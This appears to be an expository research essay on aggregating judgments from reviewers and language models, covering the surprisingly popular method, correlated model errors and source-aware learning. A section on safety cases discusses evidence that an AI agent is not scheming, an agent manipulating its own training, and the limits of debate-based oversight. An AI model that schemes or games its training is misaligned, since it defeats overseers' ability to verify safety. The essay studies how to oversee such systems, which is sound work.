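The *surprisingly popular* method, which Prelec and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to find the correct answer when most people are wrong. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. Suppose 60% of reviewers call a patch sound because its tests pass, and expect 90% of reviewers to agree. The other 40% call it flawed because they know that the tests skip the changed function, but they expect 70% of reviewers to call it sound. The average prediction for "sound" is $0.6\times90\%+0.4\times70\%=82\%$. Only 60% call it sound, so "flawed" is more common than predicted, and the method correctly picks it.

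The method works only if a minority knows the truth and expects the majority to get it wrong. If all the reviewers make the same mistake, there is no such minority. If the 40% instead believe a false rumor that they know few others have heard, the figures can be the same, and the method then picks the wrong answer.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in its model of language models answering questions, the true answer's average lead is no larger under the surprisingly popular rule than under majority voting. The paper explains that the rule corrects a bias of human crowds that is much weaker in language models. If each model's accuracy $x$ is known and the errors are independent, the best rule for two-answer questions gives each vote a weight of $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. A model that is right 90% of the time then gets a weight of 2.20 and a checker that is right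 70% of the time gets 0.85, so it takes three such checkers to outvote the model. Ai and colleagues also developed rules that replace the accuracies with statistics on how the models' answers are related, which can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. These rules consistently did better than majority voting on preference data, exam questions and a maternal health dataset.

Overlap can mislead such estimates without leaving any sign. If two checkers with accuracies $x_1$ and $x_2$ have independent errors and agree at a rate $c$, then

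$$2c-1=(2x_1-1)(2x_2-1).$$

Three checkers give three such equations, which are enough to find all three accuracies. If the three checkers each saw the model's signal through separate noise, every pair agrees 62.5% of the time, and the equations put each checker's accuracy at 75%. Their real accuracy is 70%, and 75% is how often each one matches the model's signal. Because the calculation has no correct answers to use, it treats whatever the checkers have in common as the truth. With enough checkers of this kind, an overseer would become almost certain about each patch and still be wrong about one patch in ten.

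### How much language models' errors overlap

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of pooling answers from five open-weight models, including majority voting, weighting by confidence and the surprisingly popular method. The questions all had two possible answers and covered facts, common sense, expert knowledge and forecasts. With 25 answers from each model to every question, no method was consistently more accurate than a single answer, and every method performed at chance on the forecasts. The models were better at predicting each other's answers than they were at identifying the correct ones.

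On a small set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the models were right only 5.7% of the time, while picking the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The exam's makers selected questions that earlier models had failed, so these results overstate how often a consensus is wrong, but they show that models can be wrong together. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed models a random string of characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, so shared factual beliefs can't be the only source of the overlap.

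Newer models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but an overseer who doesn't know the law can't tell which one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) finds, across 67 models, that how often the models fail together caps the gain from voting or from sending each question to a different model.

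Pooling works better for numerical estimates. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (Brenne and Meske, 2026) found that combining estimates consistently reduced error, whether they came from one model or several. Some gain is almost inevitable, because the error of an average can't exceed the average of the errors and is smaller whenever some estimates are too high and others too low, a guarantee that doesn't hold for votes on yes-or-no questions. The models also gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off, which could help an overseer decide how much to trust each one.

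### Safety cases built from many results

The same problem arises when AI agents do alignment research and somebody has to judge from their results whether the next system is safe. Bowkis gives the example of ten papers that each provide some evidence that a new agent is not *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, an error in that theory could make them all wrong.

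Suppose scheming initially has a probability of 50%, and each favorable paper is twice as likely if the agent is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, ten of them reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose the papers all rely on a theory that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming agent would produce the same favorable papers as a safe one. The same ten papers then reduce the probability only to about 9%. Another ten would barely change it if they relied on the same theory.

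Bowkis traces the overlap to human reviewers with the same biases and to common methods and assumptions in the research, as well as to the agents' shared weights and training data. Some of the overlap is hard to detect even in principle, because results can be independent in every pair and still depend on each other as a group. In the format example, this is true of the client's format, the server's format and whether the patch works. The overlap can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every result based on the assumption that it couldn't do so fails at once.

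Bowkis, with coauthors including Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, argues that existing oversight protocols don't solve this problem. Debate typically breaks a claim into steps that combine by simple logic, whereas a safety assessment has to combine uncertain results whose errors are related in complicated ways. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this, since its estimator gives probabilities for combinations of subclaims and its stability condition allows for related errors. But that condition helps only when each subclaim is very likely to be right, and a single research result may be much less certain.

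An agent could make the evidence easier to combine by choosing a few key papers, but the overseer would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis suggests having agents produce a small set of new results that sum up a large body of work, and scoring the set by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from it. Researchers could also test agents on forecasting questions that have related outcomes and whose answers the researchers eventually learn. None of these research proposals is a working method yet.

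### Knowing who said what

Product ratings and AI-written summaries often combine many reports without identifying the source of each one. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) compares a *source-blind* learner, who sees only the reports, with a *source-aware* learner, who also sees how each report's source works. The source-blind learner learns as much as if every report came from one source of average quality. The source-aware learner is always at least as well informed, and benefits when the sources vary more around the same average.

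Suppose a third of reviewers always know whether a patch is sound, a third always say "sound" and a third always say "flawed". A source-aware overseer can tell which reviewers are experts and needs only one of them to learn the answer, so ten random reviewers are enough to make her right 99% of the time. A source-blind overseer can't tell the reviewers apart. Each report she gets is right two thirds of the time, so she needs nearly 50 reports to reach the same accuracy by majority vote.

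Immorlica and colleagues prove a limit on this advantage for two states and two-valued reports. Their limit depends on the average probability of a correct report on a sound patch plus the average probability of a correct report on a flawed patch. This sum is 1 when reports are useless. If it is at least $1+\varepsilon$, the source-aware learner's advantage in large samples is equivalent to multiplying the number of reports by at most a factor on the order of $1/\varepsilon$. They conclude that a source-blind learner who gets that increase in reports does at least as well in every decision. That conclusion seems too strong for the example with experts, because a source-aware overseer can become certain, while anonymous reports always leave some doubt. If approving a flawed patch would be disastrous enough, she would still prefer to know who the experts are.

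The theorem also assumes that reports are independent once the state is known, so it doesn't cover shared errors. It also excludes fake reports, which point away from the truth more often than toward it. If half the sources always tell the truth and half always lie, a source-aware overseer can learn the answer from a single report by reversing it if it comes from a liar, while a source-blind overseer learns nothing from any number of reports.
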